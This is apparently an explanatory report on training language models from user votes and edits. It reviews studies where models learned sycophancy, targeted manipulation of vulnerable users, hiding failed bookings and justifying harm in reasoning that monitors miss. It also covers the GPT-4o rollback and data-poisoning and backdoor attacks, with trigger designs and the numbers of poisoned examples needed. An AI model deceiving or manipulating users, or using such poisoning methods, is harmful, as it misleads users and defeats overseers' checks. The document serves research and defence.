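A developer can also add examples of justified refusals to the training data. Qi and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before fine-tuning, 1.8 percent of the model's replies received the highest harmfulness rating. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised that share to 91.8 percent. When the researchers added 100 safety examples to the harmful ones, the share was 23.0 percent, which is a large improvement but still well above the original rate.

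The benefit was smaller for ordinary data. Training on Alpaca alone raised the rate from 5.5 percent to 31.8 percent. With 250 safety examples added, the rate was 21.8 percent; with 500, 19.7 percent; and with 1,000, 22.1 percent. The added examples prevented less than half of the increase, and using more than 250 made little difference. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training, which used reinforcement learning as well as examples, may have produced a kind of caution that examples alone don't restore.

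Repairing emergent misalignment seems to be easier. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 insecure programs, then trained the resulting model on secure ones. About 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 percent. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5 percent, even though the subject was different. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after longer training. The main test measured malicious answers to a fixed set of questions, so it doesn't show that a few good examples would restore refusals lost through edits.

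A company that trains on edits has to choose what kind of safety examples to add, as well as how many. If they are all refusals, the model may learn to refuse the nurse again. Pairing the refusals with answers to similar requests that deserve one would show the model the difference, and edits like the nurse's could supply some of those answers. Qi and colleagues did not test this pairing. They left the trade-off between safety and usefulness to later work, so their figures don't show how many harmless requests the safer models refused.

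## Does training on user approval teach a model to flatter or manipulate?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic reply often contains nothing that a model should refuse to write, so a company could preserve its model's refusals and still end up with a sycophantic model.

Suppose Sam is furious with a colleague, Lee, and asks the model for an email accusing Lee of sabotaging a project. The model drafts a calmer email that asks Lee what happened. Sam replaces it with the accusation and sends it. The edit triple accurately records what Sam wanted at that moment, but by the next morning Sam may wish he had sent the calmer version. If Lee did nothing wrong, the accusation is also unfair to Lee, even if Sam never regrets it.

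Sam's considered opinion would be a better guide than Sam's first reaction, but it wouldn't show whether a reply was safe. A scammer may be just as pleased with a convincing fake invoice a year after sending it. Votes and edits also rarely capture considered opinions, because people tend to vote or edit soon after reading a reply.

### An experiment with simulated votes

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model learns when its developer repeatedly trains it to win users' approval. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users in four settings:

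- **Therapy:** The user wants to do something harmful, such as gambling or drinking, and hopes the chatbot will approve.
- **Booking:** The user wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket. The booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error.
- **Advice:** The user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and may act on the answer.
- **Politics:** The user asks a question that reveals their political views.

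Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 different openings for these conversations. Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up votes and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down votes. They trained the model on both, had the updated model hold new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

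The training method was Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a relative of DPO that uses single replies marked good or bad instead of pairs. User votes are usually marks on single replies.

Harmful behavior appeared within a few cycles. In the therapy setting, a simulated pharmacist with a gambling problem talked about taking medication from work and selling it. The trained model praised the plan and gave advice on keeping it secret. In the booking setting, the model learned to hide the error by claiming that the booking had gone through, asking for more details as if nothing had happened, or suggesting that the trip had been a bad idea. In the advice setting, the model left out the risks, and simulated users became much more likely to go ahead. In the politics setting, the model was fairly sycophantic from the start and came to agree with even the most extreme views.

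The researchers saw the same pattern in three sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion weights. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best-rated conversations was slower and less reliable but gave similar results, so the problem comes from the ratings more than from KTO.

The settings were deliberately favorable to manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and users in the advice setting who took the risk always had a good experience and gave better ratings afterward. We therefore can't use the experiment to estimate how often a real product would behave this way. But the model found these strategies only by varying its replies at random and learning which ones got good ratings, and its original safety training did little to stop it.

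### When few users are manipulable

Most people wouldn't give a therapist a good rating for encouraging them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a few "manipulable" users gave good ratings to such encouragement. The model received notes on each user, which described the manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

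Even when only 2 percent of users were manipulable, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A made-up example shows why being rare doesn't protect these users. Suppose the two groups would rate the two possible replies like this:

| | Encouragement | Sensible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulable users | 9 | 4 |
| Other users | 2 | 8 |

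If the notes reveal which kind of user is asking, the model can give each group a different reply. Encouragement then earns 5 points more with manipulable users, however few of them there are. If nothing reveals it, the model has to treat everyone alike. With a share p of manipulable users, encouragement has the higher average rating only if:

$$9p+2(1-p)>4p+8(1-p)$$

This is true when p is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. When p is 2 percent, encouragement would average 2.1 and sensible advice 7.9, so the model would learn to give sensible advice.

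Removing the obvious cues from the notes didn't stop the model from targeting manipulable users. In one version, the manipulable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target people who liked red. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with manipulable users and 20 percent of those with the others.

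Behavior like this is hard to detect with general tests. Williams and colleagues gave their models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Scores often barely changed after training, and the model trained with a user population that was 2 percent manipulable scored the same as the original model. A test can detect the behavior only if its prompts contain the cues the model has learned to respond to.

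Reading the model's reasoning didn't reliably expose the manipulation either. When the researchers told the model to write out its motives before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For example, it wrote that a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction needed a small dose to keep his job. A monitor looking for a stated plan to exploit someone would usually have found none. Written reasoning also may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

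This matters for edits because the prompt in an edit triple can include a user's stored preferences, earlier messages and documents, which may give a model enough information to learn which users accept anything it writes. Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn only what annotators in general approve of.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing safety data into every training cycle. They used two public collections of human preferences about harmful and harmless replies. Harmful behavior fell only slightly in some settings, even when safety data made up 75 percent of the training set. In the therapy setting, the model stayed harmful but did better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

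The researchers then used GPT-4o mini to filter out conversations in which the model had behaved harmfully, regardless of how the user had rated them. They tested a simple instruction to look for harm, a longer set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cutoff. They also tried keeping the harmful conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was best in every setting, and the benefits didn't add up when versions were combined.

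In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. This is harder to notice, because someone with a false confirmation will eventually find out, while someone who decides not to travel may never learn that the tool failed. The filter missed this even though it had access to the error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

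In the therapy and politics settings, the filter did catch most of the harmful conversations, but the model could still become harmful by training on the borderline ones that remained. A likely explanation is that users still gave higher ratings to the slightly more encouraging ones among the acceptable conversations, and the model learned to be more encouraging than any example it had trained on. If so, a company that deletes only the clearly harmful edits from its log could still make its model more harmful.

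### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI ran into a milder form of this problem with real users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

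OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to April 29, attributes the update to too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), came out on May 2 and describes the training in more detail.

OpenAI trains its chat models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the votes probably added to the sycophancy because users can favor agreeable replies. It had also seen memory increase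 sycophancy in some cases.

This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Neither account describes a version of the update trained without the votes, and that comparison would have shown how much the votes contributed. The episode is better evidence that a company's tests can miss sycophancy than that the votes caused it.

The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, and OpenAI trusted the users over the testers. The A/B test was a poor independent check because it relied partly on votes, which OpenAI had just trained the model to win.

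Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for stopping a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. It also planned early trials with volunteers. OpenAI did not promise to stop training on votes, but in its first account it promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, without saying how it would measure this.

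### Do people prefer flattering replies?

Training on user approval would reduce flattery if people disliked it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's actions.

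The people who got endorsement from the chatbot rated its replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more, and rated their chances of returning to it with similar questions 13 percent higher. They also felt 25 percent more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Some of them probably were in the right, so not all of this was harmful. In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves as someone an online community had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and the effects on their judgment were larger.

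The study's design may exaggerate how much people like flattery. Participants saw either approval or disapproval, so the gap in ratings could partly come from a dislike of criticism. The researchers considered adding a neutral reply but found that people often read it as approval. Still, a developer choosing between these two chatbots by user ratings would pick the sycophantic one.

The ratings also leave out the other person in the conflict, who is less likely to get an apology when the reply endorses the user. Cheng and colleagues analyzed messages that participants had written to that person. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75 percent of the messages written after a disapproving reply, compared with 50 percent of those written after an endorsing one.

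Votes from real products show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for "disempowerment potential" in conversations with Anthropic's Claude, meaning that a conversation could leave users with false beliefs, replace their moral judgment with the model's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 of the 1.5 million conversations they studied from one week in December 2025.

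The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. But conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values were rated well below average.

This difference makes sense, because people can't object to a mistake until they notice it. The researchers often identified the harmful actions from users' expressions of regret, so low ratings in that group partly follow from how it was defined. The data also can't show whether the same users would have preferred a better reply, since they rated only the conversation they had. The data do show that a developer who rewards every thumbs-up will reinforce some replies that misled people.

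Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated up to 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to select among them. The share of disempowering answers selected barely changed as the number of replies increased. The reward model apparently neither favored these answers, as users did, nor penalized them much.

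### Approval from readers

Sometimes a reply is approved by its reader rather than by the user who asked for it. For example, a company might train a model on which advertisements sell, or Sam might judge an email by how Priya responds. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied this with two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts.

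For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers chose between them. The researchers used SFT to train the model on the version that most readers preferred. In a second method, they also trained the model to predict the readers' comments. They then used GPT-4o to check the trained models' writing for problems such as false claims.

Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. The table shows four of these combinations before training and after training with the second method.

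| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Misleading sales pitches, Llama | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation in social media posts, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts, Llama | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The increase for Qwen's posts is large, but Llama's posts became more accurate, and the changes in sales pitches are small. Plain SFT raised Qwen's rate of misleading pitches to 1.4 percent without making them noticeably more popular with readers. Some of the damage may therefore have come from fine-tuning in general, rather than from learning that false claims appeal to readers.

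The gains in popularity carried over to people in the one case El and Zou checked. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. This makes the simulated readers more believable as stand-ins for people, but it doesn't show that people preferred the misleading pitches in particular.

### Votes, edits and missing edits

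The studies above used votes, ratings or choices, not edited replies. How well their findings apply to edited replies depends on what the developer does with the edits, and especially on how the training treats replies that nobody changed. The table compares a reward for thumbs-up votes with three ways of training on an edit log that includes unedited replies.

| What the user does | Reward for votes | SFT on final versions | DPO on edit triples | Reward for low edit cost |
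|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys flattery and leaves it in | Likely reward | Model imitates it | No effect | Best possible score |
| Misses an error and changes nothing | Possible reward | Model imitates it | No effect | Best possible score |
| Deletes flattery | Depends on the vote | Model imitates the plainer version | Model favors the plainer version | Penalty for the flattery |
| Adds flattery | Depends on the vote | Model imitates it | Model favors it | Penalty for the plainer draft |

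An unedited reply gives DPO no training signal, because the two replies being compared are identical and cancel out. DPO therefore favors flattery only if the user writes it into the reply, not merely because a flattering reply pleased the user.

The best argument that edits are harder for a model to game than votes is that an edit takes effort and specifies what should change, whereas a user may give a charming reply a thumbs-up in a second. A user who fixes a date or deletes a compliment gives the model information that it couldn't have obtained by being charming.

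Editing also gives users more control, which isn't always good. A vote can only favor something the model has already written, while an edit can introduce a kind of reply the model would never have produced. On a companion app that allows edits, a lonely user could change "Maybe you should call your sister" to "You don't need anyone but me." Training on that edit with either SFT or DPO would push the model toward the new text. Users who most want flattery may also be the most willing to write it into the model's replies.

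Rewarding a model for replies that users edit little removes much of the protection that DPO offers, because unedited replies earn the highest reward. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and then regretted it. A typical reaction was "It wasn't me." Some had explicitly followed the model's wording. If a company had scored those drafts by how little users edited them, the ones sent unchanged would have received the top score.

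An edit-cost reward can also favor guessing over honesty. Suppose the model is writing a 20-word email for Sam and doesn't know when the meeting is. If it leaves a blank, Sam has to fill it in every time, which we can count as one change and an edit cost of 1/20 = 0.05. If it makes up a time, the guess is right with probability g, and Sam notices a wrong guess with probability d. The expected cost of guessing is then:

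$$0.05\,(1-g)\,d$$

This can't be higher than 0.05, so the blank never scores better than the guess. If the guess is right 10 percent of the time and Sam notices 70 percent of the wrong ones, the average penalty for guessing is 0.0315. With β = 0.1, the formula for the best policy would multiply the odds of guessing rather than leaving a blank by e^(0.0185/0.1), or about 1.2, which is a small push toward making things up. But when the model guesses, Sam would send the wrong time in 27 percent of the emails, and the log would record each of those as a perfect draft.

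In their theory, Misra and colleagues assume the highest edit cost that fits the log. That wouldn't help here, because the log correctly records that Sam changed nothing but doesn't show whether Sam should have changed something.

A model could further reduce how much users edit its replies by making errors harder to notice. Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues, found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead paid evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions are correct. That study involved real people, and it is a reason to take the risk seriously even when users try to check the reply. Training on edits would reward the same behavior if users corrected more convincing errors less often.

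A model could also improve its score by talking users out of making changes. Under the email to Priya, it might add that the draft follows the usual format for messages to managers and that changes could make it sound less professional. If this comment made Sam less likely to edit, an edit-cost reward would reinforce it, whether or not the comment was true. The booking model similarly learned to persuade users not to book. In both cases, the model can improve its score by weakening the user's wish to do something that would lower that score.

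These problems are likely to vary with the kind of reply. People have a reason to edit an email, a report or a piece of code, because someone else will read it or a computer will run it, but they have little reason to edit advice about their marriage, which they can simply follow or ignore. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred flattering replies when they asked for personal advice, and Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was most common in such conversations. An edit log may therefore contain little evidence about the conversations in which sycophancy does the most harm, and a developer who assumes that unedited advice is good would reward almost all the advice the model gives.

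## How many malicious edits does it take to change a shared model?

No one appears to have published an experiment measuring how many malicious edits must be planted in a training set to change a model. The closest studies used votes, mislabeled preferences or training text that the researchers wrote themselves. In several, a few hundred bad examples were enough to change a small model, but the number depended heavily on the behavior the attacker wanted and on the training method.

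Data poisoning is the planting of training examples to change how a model behaves. Honest users can also do damage, for example by correcting mistaken refusals, but their edits vary, while an attacker can repeat the same change hundreds of times.

An attacker's power depends on which parts of a training example they control:

| Source of the example | Who writes the prompt | Who writes the reply | What decides which reply is better |
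|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on a reply | User | Model | The user's vote |
| Paid comparison of two replies | Annotator | Model | The annotator's choice |
| Edited reply | User | User, in whole or part | The edited reply wins automatically |

An edit gives a user this control over the reply only if the company trains on the edited text. If the company only uses edits to score the model's replies by how much users change them, an attacker can make those replies look better or worse but can't supply a new one. The attacker then has about as much control as a user who votes on replies.

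### Voting for a false claim and writing one

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) compared these two kinds of control. They trained Zephyr 7B, a small open chat model, on 1,800 examples of ordinary feedback from a public dataset and 200 examples that promoted a false claim, such as that an invented animal called a wag lives in the African jungle. They mainly used KTO, a training method that learns from single replies marked good or bad.

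In one version, the researchers wrote the false answers directly into the training set. In the other, a simulated attacker could only send prompts and vote. The prompts sometimes got the model to state the false claim, and the attacker voted for those replies. The researchers then asked the trained models ordinary questions about the animals.

Before training, the model chose the false claim in 5 percent of multiple-choice questions. Votes alone raised this to between 51 and 65 percent, depending on the attacker's prompts, and control of the text raised it to 97 percent.

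The difference was much larger for open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. When attackers controlled the text, the model gave the false claim in 93 percent of its answers. With votes alone, it reverted to what it had learned earlier, even in training sets of 5,000 examples, 40 percent of them poisoned. Votes produced false claims only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where they appeared in just 16 percent of answers.

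Hillel and colleagues did not test edits, but the version in which users control the text is probably the better guide to them. Maliciously editing the answer to a plain question would produce nearly the same training example as those behind the 93 percent figure. If so, a company that already trains on votes would give its users far more influence over the model's answers by also letting them edit replies and training on the edits.

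The exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to real edit logs. One example in ten promoted the attacker's claims, which would be a very high share in a real log. The ordinary feedback also contained little to contradict a claim about an animal that doesn't exist, whereas a popular chatbot's log might contain many honest edits about a real medicine or company.

The training method matters too. When Hillel and colleagues repeated the votes-only experiment with DPO, they reported 11 percent for multiple-choice questions and 5 percent for open-ended ones. Their wording leaves it unclear whether the 11 percent is the rate of false answers or the increase. They call this comparable to the KTO result, but both figures are far below 51 to 65 percent.

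*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests why DPO may weaken an attack. Its experiment poisoned 10 percent of the preference pairs. Training raised the share of those pairs in which the model favored the attacker's reply from 6.5 to 98.7 percent for one model and from 1.3 to 99.6 percent for another. But this preference carried over only partly to the replies the models wrote to new prompts. DPO can widen the gap between two replies without making the preferred one likely, as in the earlier example with Sam's email.

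Votes were more effective when they pushed the model toward something it could already do. In another of Hillel and colleagues' KTO experiments, the attacker voted for code that skips the security check confirming that a program has reached the real website. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model skipped the check in 60 percent of answers to open-ended programming requests.

The researchers think this is because it is easier to strengthen an existing habit than to override what a model knows with a new fact. Refusals are probably more like the security check than the wag, because a model that refuses a request is often already able to answer it. General ability barely changed in any of these tests, so a company that checked only a standard benchmark would have noticed nothing.

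### Number or share?

Suppose a training set contains 250 malicious edits. They make up 5 percent of a set of 5,000 examples and 0.025 percent of a set of 1 million. If an attack succeeds only above a certain share, the larger set is much safer, because the attacker would need 50,000 edits to reach 5 percent. If it succeeds above a certain number, both sets are equally vulnerable, and a popular product is no safer for having more data.

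Early evidence suggested that an attack's success depends on the share of the training data that is malicious. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) simulated a malicious annotator who plants a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger was a secret word that would make the model comply with any harmful request. The researchers used a public collection of about 42,500 comparisons between replies. In some, they added the trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful reply counted as the better one.

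Swapping the labels on 212 comparisons, or 0.5 percent of the total, was enough to corrupt the reward model. On prompts with the trigger, the smaller of two reward models preferred the safer reply only 42.5 percent of the time, down from 73.3 percent. But the chat models trained with such reward models stayed safe until about 5 percent of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were poisoned.

Rando and Tramèr suggested that the share of poisoned examples matters more than the number. They pointed out that two rounds of training with 3 percent poisoned data had a weaker effect than one round with 5 percent, although the two rounds showed the model more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, since seeing the same prompts twice may teach a model less than seeing new ones. In their other comparisons, the number and the share rose together. To separate their effects, researchers have to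 keep the number of poisoned examples fixed and add clean ones.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained from scratch, with proportionally more text for the larger ones. At every size, 250 planted documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. These documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

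Their fine-tuning experiment is closer to edits, because it used prompts with planted replies. The researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and changed little as the number of harmless examples mixed with them rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

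Hillel and colleagues found a similar pattern with votes. In a test with false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false headline in 73 percent of multiple-choice questions, compared with 34 percent with no poisoned data. When the poisoned share was ten times as large, with 200 poisoned examples in a set of 2,000, the rate was only slightly higher, at 80.7 percent.

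The number of malicious edits an attacker needs can still vary widely between attacks. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on equal-sized sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool. The success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent depending on which examples were in the set. An attacker who can test examples on a similar model may therefore need far fewer than one who picks them at random.

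An attack's success also depends on its trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted text in 0.1 percent of the training data for models that run commands on a computer. They counted a test prompt as a success if the model produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. For their largest model, the success rate was 92.7 percent when the trigger was text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and 10.5 percent when it was a string of rare characters. A malicious edit could also use an ordinary phrase as its trigger, and a person reading the log would have little reason to notice it.

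### When good examples help the attacker

As in the earlier example of 10,000 edits, good edits can outweigh bad ones only if they concern the same behavior. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, none of the harmless examples showed the model refusing a request that contained the trigger, so none contradicted the backdoor.

Clean training examples can even make an attack work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no words. When the researchers fine-tuned the original model on these lists alone, it never answered questions in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time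 when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

This experiment relies on an unusual effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data written by a copy of itself, even though the data has no visible connection to the trait. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without subliminal learning. They trained the model on 600 requests from Michael for the name of a bird, each answered with a 19th-century name no longer in use. After training on this data alone, the model talked like someone from the 19th century 8.1 percent of the time when Michael asked about other things. When the researchers added 20,000 requests from other users, answered with names still in use, this rose to 71.9 percent.

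Their explanation is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. In the first experiment, Michael's name and the number lists always appear together, so training can link German to the lists, and the link has no effect when Michael asks an ordinary question. The added lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. The researchers express this with a simple formula:

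$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

L is the fraction of the trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. There are n_p poisoned examples and n_c clean ones. The variable q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c set how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger.

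With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises L to 0.76, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03. With only 100 poisoned examples, L is 0.06 even after adding the 100,000 clean examples of the same task. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results but doesn't explain why another model learned the German backdoor from 50,000 or more poisoned lists with no clean data.

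Clarke et al. and Souly et al. agree that the poisoned share of the data is a poor guide to whether an attack will work, and both found that attacks need a minimum number of poisoned examples. In Souly et al.'s experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed with every amount of clean text. In Clarke et al.'s German experiment, 400 poisoned lists failed even with 100,000 clean ones, while 500 had some effect.

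Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor in Qwen depended on it. This is probably because Souly and colleagues' poisoned examples showed the unwanted behavior openly, so the model could learn it directly. Their fine-tuning data also always included some refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, which may have provided the contrast that Clarke and colleagues had to add.

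In Clarke and colleagues' runs with 500 poisoned lists, adding more clean lists weakened the backdoor once a batch (the group of examples used for a single update) contained fewer than one poisoned list on average. Mixing in unrelated instructions also weakened the backdoor but didn't remove it as long as enough similar clean lists remained.

An edit log contains many honest edits for similar requests. Suppose an attacker edits only emails that mention a certain company, while honest users edit emails that don't mention it. The honest edits could then teach the model to produce the planted behavior only when the company is named. Honest edits would help more against an attack without a trigger, such as a false claim about a common medicine, but only if enough people corrected answers about that medicine.

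### Poison in more than one stage

A company can use the same edit triple twice, first in SFT and then in DPO. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about this, although its experiments poisoned each stage with separate examples and didn't use edits.

Their SFT data had 24,500 examples, including 4,500 refusals of harmful requests. They poisoned some of the refusals by adding a trigger to the request and replacing the refusal with a harmful answer. For DPO, they swapped labels in the same public collection of comparisons that Rando and Tramèr used. The table shows how often Qwen3 1.7B gave harmful answers to requests with the trigger after both training stages. The DPO counts assume that the researchers used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons.

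| Poisoned SFT refusals | Poisoned DPO pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (4%) | 0 | 0% |
| 0 | About 640 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| 0 | About 850 (2%) | 100% |
| About 23 (0.5%) | About 425 (1%) | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | About 210 (0.5%) | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and fourth attacks as equal in size because the percentages in each add up to 1.5. But the fourth used fewer poisoned examples, about 450 instead of 640, and still worked slightly better.

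The first row could mislead a company that tested each training stage separately. Before DPO, poisoning 90 refusals made the model give harmful answers to more than 90 percent of requests with the trigger. Clean DPO then made the backdoor seem to disappear. But in the fourth row, 23 poisoned refusals, which were harmless when followed by clean DPO, made a later attack on the DPO data more effective.

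DPO offered much less protection here than in Hillel and colleagues' experiment, possibly because the two attacks had different goals. Sanderson and colleagues' model only had to comply with requests it had learned to refuse, while Hillel and colleagues' had to accept a new fact.

Reinforcement learning with a reward model was harder to attack. Poisoning 5 percent of the reward model's comparisons had almost no effect by itself, though in larger models the attack worked when combined with poisoned SFT data. Rando and Tramèr report that their attack works even with clean SFT data, so it is unclear whether poisoned comparisons alone are enough. When the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, there are no user preferences for an attacker to poison.

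Clean training after an attack doesn't always hide a backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the more natural trigger worked 92.0 percent of the time after SFT and 91.3 percent after clean DPO, even though the DPO data came from the same public collection that Sanderson and colleagues used. That collection is about harmful requests, so it directly opposes a backdoor that makes a model answer them but has little to do with one that makes it run a command on a computer. The timing may also matter, since Hu and colleagues planted their text much earlier, in the model's general training data.

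### Getting malicious edits into a real training set

All these researchers put their poisoned examples straight into the training data, whereas someone attacking a commercial product has to get them past the company's selection process. Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, argues that getting examples into the training data is the main obstacle for attackers, rather than the number they can write. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes thumbs-up votes as one possible way to do this, because users can submit them without breaking into a company's systems, but it doesn't measure the risk.

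Researchers can estimate how much text planted on public websites ends up in training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) introduces a method for checking whether such text survives crawling, extraction and filtering. Outsiders can't easily do the same for edits, because the logs and the rules for choosing from them are private. They therefore don't know how many malicious edits a company's filters would catch, or how many the company has already trained on.

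Production models also differ from the ones tested. Apart from GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size OpenAI hasn't published, the largest model in these studies had 13 billion weights. The results don't suggest that larger models are safer. Rando and Tramèr found little difference between sizes, as did Souly and colleagues, while Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to attack. With the more natural trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1 percent for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 51.9 percent for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7 percent for one with 4 billion. These results don't show what would happen in a much larger model that goes through more rounds of training.

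Sampling could protect a company even if its filters miss every malicious edit. If the company trains on a random 2 percent of its log, about 5 of every 250 malicious edits will reach the training set on average, so an attacker would have to submit about 12,500 to get 250 in. Sampling doesn't change the malicious edits' share of the data, so it helps only if an attack's success depends on their number, as most of the newer evidence suggests.

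Whether 12,500 edits is a lot depends on the product. Tencent's CodeBuddy gets 273 requests per user per day, so about 46 people could make that many edits in a normal day if each request could produce one edit. That would be hard to arrange inside a company where every user is a known employee. It might be fairly easy on a free chatbot where anyone can open several accounts, unless the provider limits how much each user can contribute.

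## What happens when edited replies train one model after another?

A company that trains on edits will probably do so more than once, which creates a feedback loop. A model drafts replies, users edit them, the company trains on the edits, and the new model's drafts shape the next edits. Sam no longer has to change the greeting if the first update teaches the model to open emails with "Hi," so the next edit triple contains only the remaining problems. Rounds can follow each other quickly. Cursor completes one in about five hours, though it trains Composer on users' responses rather than on edited replies.

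No published experiment appears to have repeated this process for many rounds, training each model on real users' edits of the previous model's replies. Our knowledge of it comes from mathematics and from experiments that repeatedly trained models on outputs that a user, a program or another model had chosen.

### Where repeated edits lead

Misra and colleagues prove a lemma about how one round of editing changes a model's mix of replies. Let q∘π stand for the replies that users end up with after editing the drafts of a model π. Under their assumptions about users, for every prompt:

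$$\lVert q\circ\pi-\pi_\star\rVert_{TV}\;\le\;(1-\gamma)\,\lVert \pi-\pi_\star\rVert_{TV}$$

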